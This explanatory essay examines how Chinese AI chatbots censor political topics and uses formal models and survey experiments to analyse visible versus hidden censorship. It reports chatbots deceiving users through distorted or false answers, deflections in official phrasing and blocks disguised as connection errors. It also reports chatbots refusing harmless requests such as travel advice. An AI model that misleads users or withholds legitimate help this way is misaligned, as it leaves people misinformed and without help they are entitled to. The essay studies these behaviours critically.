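# Overt and covert AI censorship as tools of authoritarian power

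## What makes censorship overt or covert, and where AI applies it

Censorship is the selective withholding of information. Authoritarian governments have long censored newspapers, broadcasters, websites and social media, and more recently chatbots. A chatbot such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Kimi lets people use a website or app to put questions to a large language model (a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to write more text). China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023 and requires domestic services to pass a government review before they open to the public. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of more than 600 million people using such models in mainland China in 2024, across 188 approved providers.

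The state mostly leaves the censoring to these companies. Pan and Xu's definition of censorship in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* includes this arrangement: the government mandates a restriction, and firms carry it out because the law compels them to. Users deal only with the firm's product, so it is harder for them to tell whether a restriction comes from the state or the firm.

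Censorship can help a regime stay in power by keeping people ignorant or by intimidating them. People who never hear of a protest can't join it or draw conclusions from it. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a topic can intimidate users, or at least remind them that the state cares about the topic and can make a company obey. These aims call for opposite designs, because censorship has to be noticed to serve as a reminder but keeps people ignorant best when it goes unnoticed. UC Irvine School of Law's *Fear or Friction?* (2014), the abstract of a lecture by the political scientist Margaret Roberts, presents the same two possibilities for Chinese social media, where Roberts's evidence favoured covert censorship.

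Roberts (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, sorts censorship methods into three modes. Fear is censorship that threatens punishment, so that people silence themselves. Friction makes information slower or more expensive to get without making it inaccessible, as the Great Firewall does to foreign websites that readers in China can still reach through a virtual private network. Flooding swamps the unwelcome story with distracting or flattering material. In an interview with Chen (2020), in *Molly Roberts on Censored*, Roberts added that fear works only if people know what is forbidden and how they will be punished, whereas friction works on people who don't know that anything is being censored.

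Showing censorship is risky, though, because observers treat it as a signal of things they can't see directly and may draw conclusions the regime doesn't want. As Roberts told Farrell in *China is weaponizing online distraction*, a visible block also shows that the government has something to hide and can send people looking for it.

### Noticing and attribution

Censorship is overt when the person it affects can recognise it as a restriction, and covert when that person does not notice it. A separate question is whether someone who notices it blames the state, the company or a technical fault.

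Users can notice a restriction without knowing that the government imposed it, although a police notice on a web page makes both clear. Roberts (2014), in *Fear, Friction, and Flooding*, describes what happened after Google stopped censoring its search results in China in 2010. The government slowed Google's services there, letting through only about a quarter of requests to Gmail. The delays were hard to miss, yet many of the young people Roberts interviewed that summer did not know that the government had caused them, and most of those who had used Gmail had moved to Chinese providers. A minority did know, and put up with the delays as an act of defiance. This evidence comes from interviews, not an experiment, and the people who knew may have been more political to begin with. Still, users' beliefs about the cause of the delays seem to explain much of why some left and others stayed.

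When a chatbot replies "this is beyond my scope", the restriction is overt because the user notices it, but who or what is responsible is much less certain. The phrase describes a limit of the product, so the user might reasonably conclude that the program lacks the information, that the company is being cautious, or that the question triggered a safety rule. Chatbots everywhere decline some requests, and "Sorry, I can't help with that" is also the stock reply to someone who asks how to build a bomb. Even researchers have trouble telling censorship from other kinds of refusal. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which compares how models from several countries answer questions about politicians, found that some replies it had coded as refusals were only statements that the model had no information about the person, and it warns against reading every refusal as intentional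 censorship. Ordinary users may not try very hard to find the cause. Roberts notes that many people in China who run into censorship may attribute it to an internet error or a computer problem.

Sometimes a censored topic doesn't seem political. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. A tourist would notice the refusal but have little reason to suspect the state was involved.

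### One question, four replies

Suppose residents of a Chinese city protested against a chemical plant last spring, and a newcomer asks a chatbot whether there were protests and how neighbours could petition against the plant. The example is invented, but each reply below has real counterparts.

The chatbot may refuse, saying outright that it will not or cannot answer. The newcomer notices the refusal but has to guess its cause.

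The chatbot may also start to answer, writing a paragraph or two about the protest before an error message replaces the text. This is harder to miss than a refusal, and the newcomer can no longer assume that the system was unable to answer. But the error message can obscure why the answer disappeared. When Ablove and colleagues asked Alibaba's chatbot Qwen who leads China, the network traffic carried a complete and correct answer naming Xi Jinping. The user's screen showed a message that began "Uh-oh! There was an issue connecting to Qwen2.5-Max" and went on to a content security warning. A user who reads only the first sentence will blame the connection, and even the full message reveals only that the answer was blocked for its content, not who blocked it.

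A third possibility is deflection, a reply that withholds help without admitting it. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) documents an example from Kimi. Asked for help with a lawful petition in a Canadian city, Kimi gave a practical organising plan. When the researchers changed only the place names to Chinese ones, the reply instead described citizens' right to express opinions in accordance with the law and pointed to official channels. Most users who saw only the second reply would probably not notice the deflection, since it gives little cause for suspicion. Those who did notice would find it easier to attribute than a refusal, because the reply uses the state's own phrasing.

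The last form is distortion, in which an answer omits key facts, disputes the premise or states falsehoods. Pan and Xu found all three. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one. A question about internet censorship drew an answer about how the government manages the internet according to law, with no mention of the Great Firewall. Another answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. In the invented case, the chatbot might answer that the plant has broad local support. Because the answer looks complete, the newcomer notices no censorship to attribute to anyone. Distortion is also the hardest form for outsiders to attribute, because models also produce false statements when nobody has censored them. Pan and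 Xu acknowledge that thin training data can yield the same kind of error as a deliberate filter.

### Visible to whom?

The same reply can be overt censorship to one person and covert to another. A neighbour who had marched against the plant would immediately spot the distortion that the newcomer would miss. Pan and Xu make a similar distinction between politically informed users, who often ask sensitive questions just to test the system and learn little from the result, and less aware users, who want the facts and don't get them. Long before chatbots, Roberts found a similar divide between journalists, activists and people with large online followings, who deal with censors constantly, and most of the public, who do not see what is missing.

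The company sees much more than any user. Ablove and colleagues found that when ByteDance's Doubao and Baidu's chatbot blocked conversations, their traffic included risk codes that users never saw on screen. The public sees almost nothing of a private chat unless someone shares a screenshot.

Foreigners can often see the restrictions better than the people living under them, because they can put the same question to Chinese and foreign models and compare the answers. Ablove and colleagues repeated their tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and found the same blocking in each place, so researchers abroad can get at least a fair idea of how these filters work. Users in China learn nothing from these tests unless the findings reach them.

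Political scientists have not settled how much the visibility of censorship matters. In *Information Control in Autocracies*, a review of the field, Talgatova (2026) treats overtness as an attribute that any tool of control may have or lack, and lists visibility and plausible deniability as possible topics for future research.

### Three places to censor a chatbot

A developer builds a model in stages, and each stage offers an opening.

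Censorship can first enter a model through the text it learns from. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from huge quantities of text, so it can't learn what that text leaves out. Pan and Xu point out that decades of deletion have left Chinese online text with little about protests and similar events, so a model may have gaps there even if its developer never set out to censor it. Models made outside China may be affected too. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) compares what ChatGPT wrote about the Uyghur people when asked in the simplified characters of mainland China and in the traditional characters common in Taiwan, and presents the contrast as an example of censorship carried over from the training text. A user who asks in only one script would not see the difference. Fortune (2026) reported on research that traced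 Chinese propaganda into training data, but noted that the evidence did not show Beijing deliberately manipulating the American companies' models.

In later training, developers show the model examples of instructions and good replies, then reward the kinds of answer they want and discourage the others. This teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it can also teach it to refuse or deflect political questions, or to distort its answers to them. Users can see a refusal but usually can't tell when a model has been trained to omit something, although some models display reasoning that reveals the omission. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) took the 99 topics most often censored in its source data and counted relevant keywords in the reasoning text that DeepSeek's R1 model writes before answering. In nearly every case, the reasoning contained clearly more of these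 keywords than the final answer did.

The last place where censorship can be applied is the service filter, software around the model that checks the user's prompt, the model's answer or both, and can block or delete them. Because the filter sits outside the model, the same model can behave differently depending on how users access it. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports an accidental example from tests of models on company reports. Kimi refused 20 questions as "high risk" through the developer's own interface, but answered all of them when the researchers sent identical requests through a third-party intermediary.

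Filters usually leave the most visible traces, and training text the fewest. Ablove and colleagues call filters "overt" and trained-in behaviour "covert". This is a sensible way to sort mechanisms, but users can still mistake a filter's block for the chatbot's own refusal. When DeepSeek's filter stops a question before the model answers, no warning appears on screen, and the researchers had to inspect the network traffic to tell the block from a refusal by the model. Doubao displays the refusal text for its blocks as if it were a normal reply, with only a brief pop-up beside it.

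Where a restriction is applied also affects how far it spreads. Liu and colleagues observe that a filter works only on the provider's own service, while any restriction trained into the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, is present in every copy that people download and run elsewhere. Foreign users who run a downloaded Chinese model therefore avoid the provider's filter, which is the most visible part of the censorship.

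### Deleting a post and refusing a request

Most of what researchers know about Chinese censorship comes from social media, where censors remove posts after they are published. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) could study these removals because deletion leaves evidence. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, they downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors reached them, then checked later to see which were gone. In place of a missing post, they often found a notice that the page had been deleted or was under investigation, sometimes with two cartoon police officers.

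A refusal leaves no such gap, because the text never existed and only the person who asked knows that anything happened. Even that person may lose the record. Pan and Xu report that certain prompts made Baidu's Ernie Bot suggest a change of topic, after which the earlier conversation disappeared from the chat history. Deletion is partly hidden too, since most readers never notice that a stranger's post is missing. But a deleted post had an author and perhaps some readers who could discuss its removal, while people who are refused in private have no easy way to learn about one another.

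Liu and colleagues stress that a platform decides what may circulate, whereas a chatbot's refusals also restrict help with ordinary tasks such as drafting, translating and organising. This is relevant to collective-action potential, a recurring idea in research on China that refers to how much a text or request would help people organise together, as opposed to voicing an opinion. King and colleagues proposed it as an alternative to the view that censors simply remove criticism of the state. They classified an event as having this potential if it involved protest or crowds forming offline, people who had organised such action before, or nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protest in the past. Praise or blame of the government did not affect the classification. One of the most heavily censored events they found was a rush to buy salt after the Fukushima nuclear accident, set off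 by a false rumour that iodine in salt protects against radiation.

Liu and colleagues apply the idea of collective-action potential to single requests. Help with a statement criticising a policy has low potential, while help with organising a public petition against the same policy has high potential. King and colleagues, by contrast, supposed that censors judged an event and then removed any post that discussed it, without weighing each post's power to mobilise. A chatbot's developer has no fixed set of posts to remove and has to set a boundary in advance for requests that users can word however they like.

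## Formal theory: when a regime gains by showing censorship and when by hiding it

Economists and political scientists have written formal models of both strategies. Each model is a simple game in which a ruler knows something the public doesn't, the public draws conclusions from what the ruler does, and everyone acts on their resulting beliefs. Nobody built the models below with chatbots in mind, and the best-known argument for showing control is about propaganda rather than censorship. The models are still useful because each has explicit conditions that must hold for visible or hidden control to help a ruler, and chatbots meet some of those conditions poorly.

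### A display that a weak regime can't afford

Much official propaganda is dull or absurd, and governments keep paying for it even though audiences mock it, which is odd if the aim is to persuade. In *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), the political scientist Haifeng Huang proposed that people don't have to believe the message to learn something from the government's ability to impose it on them. His example in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018) is Xinwen Lianbo, the main news programme on Chinese state television, which is broadcast to the whole country at seven every evening although many viewers dislike it and make fun of it. A post on the blog Abandoned Footnotes, which borrows the title *Propaganda as Signaling*, compares this with Trajan's Column in Rome. The column's 184 carved scenes wind up to a height of thirty metres, and hardly anyone can make them out from the ground. The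 historian Paul Veyne thought this didn't matter, since the column showed Trajan's greatness by its excess.

An impressive act reveals strength only if a weak regime couldn't have managed it. That gives a condition:

cost to the strong regime ≤ deterrence benefit < cost to the weak regime

The deterrence benefit is what a regime gains when would-be protesters think it is strong and stay at home. To use invented numbers, suppose a strong regime loses 2 by performing the act, a weak one loses 8, and either gains 5 from deterrence. The strong regime performs the act because it comes out 3 ahead, while the weak regime doesn't because it would end up 3 behind. Suppose also that citizens initially think there is a 0.4 chance that their state is strong. If they see the act, they raise that to 1, because only a strong state would perform it, and if they don't, they lower it to 0. Game theorists call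 this a separating equilibrium because the two kinds of regime behave differently, so citizens can tell them apart.

This works only if people are unsure how strong the state is, yet have a fair idea how much of a burden the act would be for a strong state and for a weak one. They must also notice the act and know who is behind it. The Abandoned Footnotes post accepts Huang's main point but finds that Huang's survey of students leaves the mechanism unclear, because those who remembered more propaganda may simply have been better at judging how strong their government was.

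Extending the theory from propaganda to censorship adds a difficulty, because censorship may succeed without anyone noticing it, while propaganda cannot. *Propaganda in Autocracies* (Huang, 2024), a review of a book by Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter, also notes that heavy-handed propaganda works as a signal because everyone knows that it is absurd. The chatbot equivalent is probably a block on a fact that every user already knows, such as the name of China's leader. Such a block can't keep anybody ignorant, so it could achieve little except a display of power. But when Qwen blocked this question, its message began by attributing the failure to the connection, which is a poor way to display power.

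### When AI makes the act cheap

Suppose AI lowers the cost of censorship to 1 for the strong regime and 3 for the weak one. A weak regime that could never have paid enough people to read and delete posts can now use software instead, and it gains by censoring because the benefit of 5 exceeds the cost of 3. If both kinds of regime censor, a citizen who sees censorship can't use it to tell which kind she lives under, so she still puts the chance of a strong regime at 0.4.

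An act that proves nothing may not deter anyone, so whether the weak regime censors every time depends on how likely people must think it is that the state is strong before they stay at home. If a 0.4 chance is enough, and a state that didn't censor would look certain to be weak, then the full 5 is still at stake and both kinds of regime censor. Censoring doesn't make either look stronger, but either would do worse by stopping. If deterrence instead shrinks in proportion to belief, a belief of 0.4 is worth only 2 to the weak regime, less than the 3 it loses by censoring. With these numbers, it would censor in four cases out of nine, and people who saw censorship would put the chance of a strong state at 0.6. The weak regime's low burden from censoring weakens the signal in both versions, but eliminates it only in the first.

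The level of the costs also matters less than whether the benefit lies between them. Had AI cut the costs to 1 for the strong regime and 6 for the weak one, the weak regime would still have stayed out and the signal would have survived. AI therefore weakens the argument for showing censorship only if it lowers the weak regime's cost below the benefit.

A defender of Huang's view can reply that making companies use the software is harder than producing it, including rich companies whose customers would prefer an uncensored chatbot. Huang's review offers some support for this. In Gabon in the 1990s, protests, strikes and pressure from France forced President Bongo to accept term limits and legalise independent newspapers. Huang suggests that a ruler's power over society may explain both how far institutions constrain the ruler and whether the media are completely subjugated. By the same reasoning,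 if every chatbot in a country is censored, its government can make companies comply. One could put the 2 and the 8 back into the example, this time as the costs of compelling an industry.

The reply seems right but limited, and it changes what a user has to notice. One refusal shows only that one chatbot declined to answer. To read it as a sign of state power, the user has to think that the company would rather have answered and that the government stopped it, which is the problem of attribution again. A user who gets much the same refusal from three chatbots has better grounds for that conclusion. Even then, companies may obey because they want to sell in a large market, and a country can have a large market without having an especially strong government.

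### Looking competent

In Huang's theory, people are unsure whether the state is strong enough to punish them, whereas in Guriev and Treisman's *How Modern Dictators Survive* (2015), they are unsure whether the leader is good at running the country. Guriev and Treisman call a regime that survives by managing what people believe about the leader's competence an informational autocracy. Its leader wants to be popular rather than feared. Their examples include Fujimori's Peru, Putin's Russia and Orbán's Hungary.

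The model has a dictator who is either competent or incompetent, a small elite who know which, and a mass of citizens who don't. The citizens judge by their own living standards, by state propaganda and by whatever the elite manage to tell them through private media. If enough of them conclude that the dictator is incompetent, they revolt. The dictator can pay for convincing propaganda, censor the elite's messages, buy the elite's silence or hire more police. But all of these cost money that would otherwise raise the public's living standards, so a dictator who spends too much on them starts to look incompetent.

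In the model, a dictator turns to serious repression only after gentler methods have failed, provided that repression isn't too cost-effective. The public understands this, so it takes violence as a sign that the regime is incompetent and therefore vulnerable, whereas in Huang's account an open display of power signals strength. Guriev and Treisman argue that this risk of looking weak is why modern dictators often hide their part in killings that earlier ones would have publicised. They describe Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore as a pioneer of this approach who advised Chinese and Malaysian leaders to conceal violence.

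Their argument about concealment concerns violence and applies to censorship only by analogy, though the analogy is fairly natural. A leader with good unemployment figures has no obvious reason to stop a chatbot from discussing them, so a chatbot's refusal suggests that the figures are bad. An answer that leaves out the worst figures doesn't raise this suspicion unless someone notices the omission.

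The model also has two stable outcomes. The dictator censors the elite in one and buys them off in the other. When both are possible, buying them off always gives the dictator better odds of survival. Guriev and Treisman contrast Iran, which had the world's strictest limits on internet content at the time, with Morocco, where the monarchy relied more on patronage and left the internet fairly open. Chinese AI companies partly fit both outcomes. The law compels them to censor, but a company that censors itself and keeps its access to the market is also somewhat like the Chinese editors Guriev and Treisman describe, whose bonuses and advertising contracts depended on loyalty.

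Guriev and Treisman keep their model simple by treating the mass of citizens as identical and leaving out the problem of coordinating a protest. They also say that China only partly fits their type, because its institutions come from totalitarian communism, while most of their other examples began as flawed democracies.

### What people infer from silence

Hiding bad news works less well when people expect censorship. *State Censorship* (Shadmehr and Bernhardt, 2015) models this problem. In the model, a citizen who hears no news knows that the ruler has reasons to suppress bad news, and so thinks less of the regime.

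The more a ruler censors, the less reassuring it is for citizens to hear no bad news. Suppose that 30 of a hypothetical country's 100 cities have had a corruption scandal and that reporters find out about 24 of them. Without censorship, 76 cities have no scandal in the news, and 6 of those, about 8 per cent, are corrupt. If the ruler suppresses half of the 24 reports, 88 cities have no scandal in the news, and 18 of those, about 20 per cent, are corrupt. If the ruler suppresses all of the reports, no city has a scandal in the news, and citizens learn nothing from the silence because the share of corrupt cities among the quiet ones is the same 30 per cent as in the whole country.

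In the actual model, news can be anything from excellent to terrible. The citizen revolts when

r × (R − expected γ − ε) > (1 − r) × μ

where r is the chance that a revolt succeeds, R is the average gain from a successful one, γ is how good life under the regime is, ε is the citizen's private feeling about the matter, and μ is the expected punishment for failure. The media sometimes discover γ. When they do, the ruler can let them publish it or pay a cost, c, to suppress it. The result is a cutoff. The ruler suppresses any news worse than the cutoff and lets the rest through, including some that is mildly bad, because silence would make the citizen suspect something worse. For the same reason, a country with strong media has a lower cutoff. Where reporters usually find things out, silence looks suspicious, and only very bad news is worth suppressing.

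More surprisingly, the ruler in the model would always do better by censoring slightly less than this. When a damaging story appears, the ruler considers only whether suppressing that story is worthwhile. This ignores how habitual suppression affects the way the citizen interprets every silence, even when there is no bad news to hide. A ruler who could make a binding promise to censor slightly less would gain more from the extra trust than they would lose from the extra bad news. Shadmehr and Bernhardt suggest that delegating censorship to officials, under rules that punish them for deviating, might serve as such a promise. A chatbot's filter also sets the limits in advance, but users can't check what those limits are, so the filter won't make silence any more reassuring.

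It follows that when censorship costs almost nothing, a small rise in its cost hurts the ruler, but above a critical level a rise helps, because the public can count on the cost to restrain the ruler. A technology that makes expensive censorship somewhat cheaper should therefore leave the ruler worse off at first, and help only once the cost is already low. AI could plausibly take a regime through both stages.

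This analysis depends on Shadmehr and Bernhardt's assumption that the citizen cannot tell a suppressed story from no story. They also assume a single representative citizen and media that publish whatever they find unless the ruler stops them. A chatbot's refusal breaks the first assumption. If a chatbot refuses questions about the 24 cities with suppressed scandals and answers questions about the other 76, anyone who knows this pattern can tell from a refusal that the city is corrupt, even without learning the details. A developer could restore the ambiguity by refusing questions about all 100 cities. Careless filters that block innocent questions, perhaps including the one about the Great Wall, may accidentally restore a little of it.

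Distortion avoids the problem more easily. The chatbot can say that all 100 cities are clean, and users who trust it will believe this. Users who know that it always says this will go back to their earlier estimate of 30 per cent. A false answer therefore serves the regime better than plain silence only while users don't know how the chatbot behaves, so the regime has to consider how likely they are to find out.

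Suppose a regime gains 4 by hiding something and loses 10 if it is caught. If the chance of detection is p, hiding yields 4 − 10p on average, so the regime benefits as long as p is below 0.4. This assumes that it keeps the 4 even when caught. If detection wipes out the gain as well, the limit drops to about 0.29. The chance of detection may be below either limit in a single conversation, but it rises with the number of users, and chatbots have many. If each user independently has a 1 per cent chance of spotting a distortion, the chance that at least one of them does so passes 0.4 with 51 users. However, the regime probably doesn't lose the full 10 when only one person notices, because a loss that large takes publicity.

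### A firewall that people can climb

Visible control can help a regime without displaying its strength. *Segment and Rule* (Heo and Zerbini, 2026) argues that a regime can gain more obedience from a barrier people can get around, such as the Great Firewall, than from one they cannot.

Their reasoning is easiest to follow with a population whose hostility to the regime runs evenly from 0 to 1. The government is doing either well or badly, with equal chances, and people comply if they think the chance that it is doing well is greater than their own hostility. If nobody can read foreign news, the friendlier half complies. If everybody can read it, they all comply when the news is good and none do when it is bad, which again averages out at half. But suppose that access costs just enough to put off the friendlier half. They never look, and they comply whatever happens. The hostile half pay,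 learn the truth and comply when the news is good. Average compliance rises to three quarters. (Good news in this sense can simply be foreign media, no friends of the regime, reporting that things are bad abroad.)

In this model, leaders who are doing well and leaders who are doing badly make access equally difficult. Everyone can see the friction the firewall creates, but citizens can't infer from it which kind of leader they have.

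The scheme works only if the regime's opponents want foreign content more than its supporters do, for reasons other than the news in it. That may be true of banned films. It seems less likely for a foreign chatbot, which a loyal accountant might want just as much as a dissident would. Heo and Zerbini find that when hostility to the regime is weakly linked or unrelated to the appeal of foreign content, the leader sets the barrier to access high enough to keep everyone out. It is also not obvious that chatbots let a ruler do better by sending each citizen a different message. *The Dictator's Dilemma*, another theoretical paper, finds that when citizens choose which individual sources to listen to, a dictator can't do better than addressing everyone in public.

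### Why one refusal doesn't reach the crowd

Another advantage of public messages concerns protest. People are more willing to march if they expect others to, because a large crowd is safer than a small one and more likely to win. Everyone is therefore guessing what everyone else will do.

Imagine 100 neighbours, each of whom would join a march against a chemical plant only if at least 30 others were going. Each learns separately that the state is strong and ready to punish marchers, but believes that nobody else knows. They may still turn out, because each may expect enough others to make the march fairly safe. The warning deters them best when it is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Each neighbour then expects the others to stay at home, and stays at home too.

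A nightly broadcast on every channel is good at producing common knowledge because viewers know their neighbours get it too. Huang makes the related point in the 2018 article that heavy-handed propaganda may remind people that other citizens also know the state is powerful. A refusal in a private chat produces very little common knowledge, since only the person who asked sees it. It produces somewhat more if the user shares a screenshot, or knows that every provider works under the same rules and can therefore guess that others would be refused too.

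But the same privacy also protects the regime, because a user angered by a refusal can't tell whether anyone else is angry. Backlash is therefore as hard to spread as fear. If refusals frighten few people and provoke few, a regime might reasonably accept them as a by-product of withholding information, without relying on them to intimidate anyone.

Deterrence does not always need common knowledge either. If 80 of the 100 neighbours each got a private warning and were too frightened to go, the march would fail even though none of them knew about the others' warnings. But each warning would have to be frightening enough on its own to keep its recipient at home.

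### Threats that people know about

*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models this sort of fear, with each person deciding individually how much to say. Each person has a level of dissent they would like to express, between 0 and 1, and a boldness, meaning how much they mind holding back. The authority chooses its tolerance (how much dissent it lets pass), its surveillance (how likely it is to notice someone) and the severity of its punishments. Stronger dissent is easier to notice.

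Who falls silent depends on the kind of punishment. Under uniform punishment, every offence the authority notices gets the same penalty. Under proportional punishment, the penalty grows with the offence. For an authority that tolerates no dissent, with surveillance of 0.5 and severity of 4, and people with boldness of 5, the model's formulas imply that uniform punishment silences everyone whose desired dissent is below about 0.67, while those above it say everything they want to. A mild complaint is not worth the risk when it carries the same penalty as a serious one. Under proportional punishment, people whose desired dissent is no more than 0.75 speak freely and accept the risk, and those who would like to go further stop at 0.75. Daymude and colleagues think that China and Russia are closer to the proportional case, which would help explain why mild grumbling, such as the "lying flat"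 meme about refusing to overwork, is common there.

For any population, there is a policy that silences everyone. The authority tolerates no dissent, sees everything and threatens a punishment too severe for even the boldest person to risk. Since everyone complies, it never has to punish anybody. Few governments could introduce such a policy overnight, so Daymude and colleagues also simulated an authority that starts from a moderate policy and keeps any small change that lowers its costs. In one run with 100,000 people, the authority first grew more tolerant, because punishing nearly everyone was too costly. It then tightened step by step, and people censored themselves a little more each time, until almost no dissent was left. Bolder populations held out for longer. When boldness was high enough and the average desire to dissent was moderate, the authority almost never ended up suppressing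 dissent.

These results apply only to overt control. The people in the model know the authority's policy or can at least estimate it, and the result about total silence also requires them to find the threat fully credible. People don't censor themselves to avoid a punishment they have never heard of. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, seems to have understood this when it told internet users in 2015 that "the cyber police are right by your side".

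A chatbot's refusal conveys much less. It gives the user some idea of what the regime tolerates, but almost none of whether anyone is watching or what the punishment would be. Surveillance and punishment seem to matter more. Daymude and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which personal legal threats and the certainty of government surveillance made people censor themselves more than laws about what they could say did. A user who suspects that the company reports sensitive questions to the police might be frightened by a refusal that would only annoy someone else. The model also leaves out any effect that people have on one another's courage, so it can't show how far a shared screenshot would spread fear or anger.

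Fear and persuasion can also work together. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, harsher punishment of opponents makes propaganda more effective, so the regime uses more of it. A government may therefore have good reason to threaten activists openly while slanting what everyone else reads.

### Repression that nobody counts

Counting a regime's open acts of repression is a bad way to measure how repressive it is if it can also choose hidden methods. Titova, Canen and colleagues (2026) show in *Revealed and Concealed Repression* that the count can move in the opposite direction from actual repression. Shadmehr is a co-author, and the model again has a public that can't tell hidden action from no action.

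Activists decide whether to organise. If they do, the regime can give in to them, repress them openly, or repress them and spend resources to conceal it. The public then decides whether to protest, without being sure whether the activists' success would make life better or worse. The regime is more willing to give in to activists whose success would benefit the public, so when it represses activists openly, the public becomes less confident that their success would be beneficial. This gives the regime a reason to repress some activists openly. When concealment takes few enough resources, the regime conceals its repression of activists whether their success would help or harm the public.

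Suppose that 100 groups have organised, and that half of them would benefit the public if they succeeded. At first, concealment is cheap enough to use in 20 cases. Among the other 80, the regime openly represses all 40 harmful groups and 8 of the 40 beneficial ones, and gives in to the remaining 32. Observers count 48 cases of repression, and the true number is 68. Then concealment gets cheaper, and the regime uses it in 60 cases. Of the 40 groups left over, it openly represses 20 harmful ones and 4 beneficial ones, and gives in to 16. Observers now count 24 cases, half as many as before, and may well congratulate the government. The true number has risen to 84. Some of the open repression has gone out of sight, and the regime has also begun to repress groups that it would once have given in to. (The numbers are invented, but the proportions follow the model's equations.)

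Even the true count of repression, open and hidden, excludes activists who were too frightened to organise, so a regime that deterred everyone would have a count of zero.

The evidence from real regimes is suggestive at best. Titova and colleagues compared political killings under Brazil's military government between 1964 and 1979 with the share of submitted books by Brazilian authors that it banned. The regime hid the killings but did little to hide the bans. Newspapers sometimes ran poems and recipes where the censors had removed an article. Years with more killings tended to have less book censorship (a correlation of −0.45). However, this correlation is based on annual figures for only sixteen years, and killing people and banning books differ in many ways besides how visible they are.

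Titova and colleagues also estimated total repression in Russia from 2020 to 2025, using reports of attacks on civilians and polls about the opposition. Open repression rose while their index of total repression stayed near its maximum throughout, which suggests that much of the earlier repression was hidden. It is hard to know how much weight to give this result, because their formula produces a value near the maximum whenever approval of the opposition barely falls after open repression, and the polls come from a firm with links to the Russian government. The formula also assumes that the public knows how the regime behaves and updates its beliefs correctly, and in the basic version of the model, concealment never fails.

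In this model, censorship mainly serves to conceal other kinds of repression, but the same reasoning could apply to censorship itself. Suppose a provider retrains its chatbot to give smooth, slanted answers to half the questions it used to refuse. Anyone who measures censorship by counting refusals will report that the chatbot has become more open. And if slanting is easier and draws fewer complaints than refusing, the provider may also start to slant answers on topics it used to leave alone.

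## Survey experiments on displays of state power

If the signalling argument is right, a display of state power should make people less willing to challenge the government without improving their opinion of it. Researchers have tested this in China and Kazakhstan by showing people propaganda, or telling them that the authorities might be watching, and then asking what they thought and what they would do. None of these studies used chatbot refusals, so the results apply to AI censorship only to the extent that a refusal resembles what the participants saw or were told.

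### Lectures that most students ignored

Chinese universities require courses in political education, which students tend to regard as a nuisance. When Huang surveyed students at one university for the 2015 paper on signalling, only 8.0 per cent reported studying for these courses even somewhat actively. The others listened casually or not at all, crammed before the exam or skipped classes. Huang used students' recall of course content to measure how much propaganda had got through to them. Those who recalled more were no more satisfied with China's system of government, but they were more likely to think the regime was strong at keeping control and less willing to take part in dissent.

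This survey finding is a correlation. Nobody assigned students to hear different amounts of propaganda, and those who remember lectures well may differ from their classmates in other ways. Huang's analysis controlled for academic standing, family income and party membership, among other factors. A comment signed "HF" under the blog post *Propaganda as Signaling* explains that, among students with similar grades, how much each one remembers depends on chance and personal quirks, so it can stand in for exposure. Comparing similar students partly addresses the concern that better students are simply better judges of the government's strength. It does less to rule out reverse causation, since students who already think the state is powerful have good reason to learn what it wants them to repeat.

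### A poem for the General Secretary

An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning who sees the propaganda. In April 2016, Huang recruited 598 people through a Chinese crowdsourcing site and sent them to an anonymous survey on an American website. One group saw a gushing poem by a state news editor about Xi Jinping's tour of state media, with a photograph of a slogan pledging Central Television's absolute loyalty. Another read an editorial attacking Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had publicly challenged Xi's demand that the media be loyal to the Party. A third read a report that 95 per cent of overseas viewers were satisfied with state television's New Year gala, which Chinese internet users had widely ridiculed. The control group saw no propaganda. All participants then answered questions about the country and its government and said whether they would join a "collective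 walk", a well-understood code word for a protest.

People who had seen propaganda were less willing to protest, by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 7 points out of 100. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of 0.028 and a plausible range of about 1 to 12 points. They also had a worse opinion of the regime. A 0-to-5 index that adds up five answers fell by 0.19, or an average of just under 4 points out of 100 per answer. The clearest change among the five was a greater interest in moving abroad, up by about 5 points.

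The gala report, the blandest of the three messages, had no detectable effect on opinion. Willingness to protest still fell by about 6 points in that group, but the evidence for this drop on its own is weak.

The propaganda made participants more critical of the government but less willing to act on their criticism, much as the theory predicts. But Huang does not report asking how strong participants thought the state was, so the claim that propaganda worked by signalling strength depends on ruling out other explanations. Huang's data suggest one such explanation, which is that people who would rather leave the country may see less point in protesting to improve it. Caution probably doesn't explain the results, because participants who suspected that the government was behind the survey would presumably have praised it more, and these participants praised it less.

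### What people expect of one another

A later Chinese experiment did measure views of the state's strength, and its results supported the theory less. In July and August 2018, 895 internet users saw one of four pieces of state media or none. The pieces were a polished one-minute video about China's achievements and three articles, one praising the country's space programme, one calling it the world's largest democracy and one describing the worldwide popularity of Xi's book. Participants gave their own views and then guessed how an average person who had seen the same material would answer.

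The propaganda did not noticeably raise participants' own estimate of the government's ability to maintain stability, perhaps because the control group already put this at 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. The signalling model requires people to be unsure how strong the state is, and these participants weren't very unsure. The propaganda had a larger effect on their views of other people. It raised their estimate of how the average person would rate the government's ability by about 7 points out of 100. Their own support for the regime rose by about 4 points, and the support they attributed to others by about 9. They also expected others to be less willing to protest, by 5 or 6 points, while their own willingness did not change.

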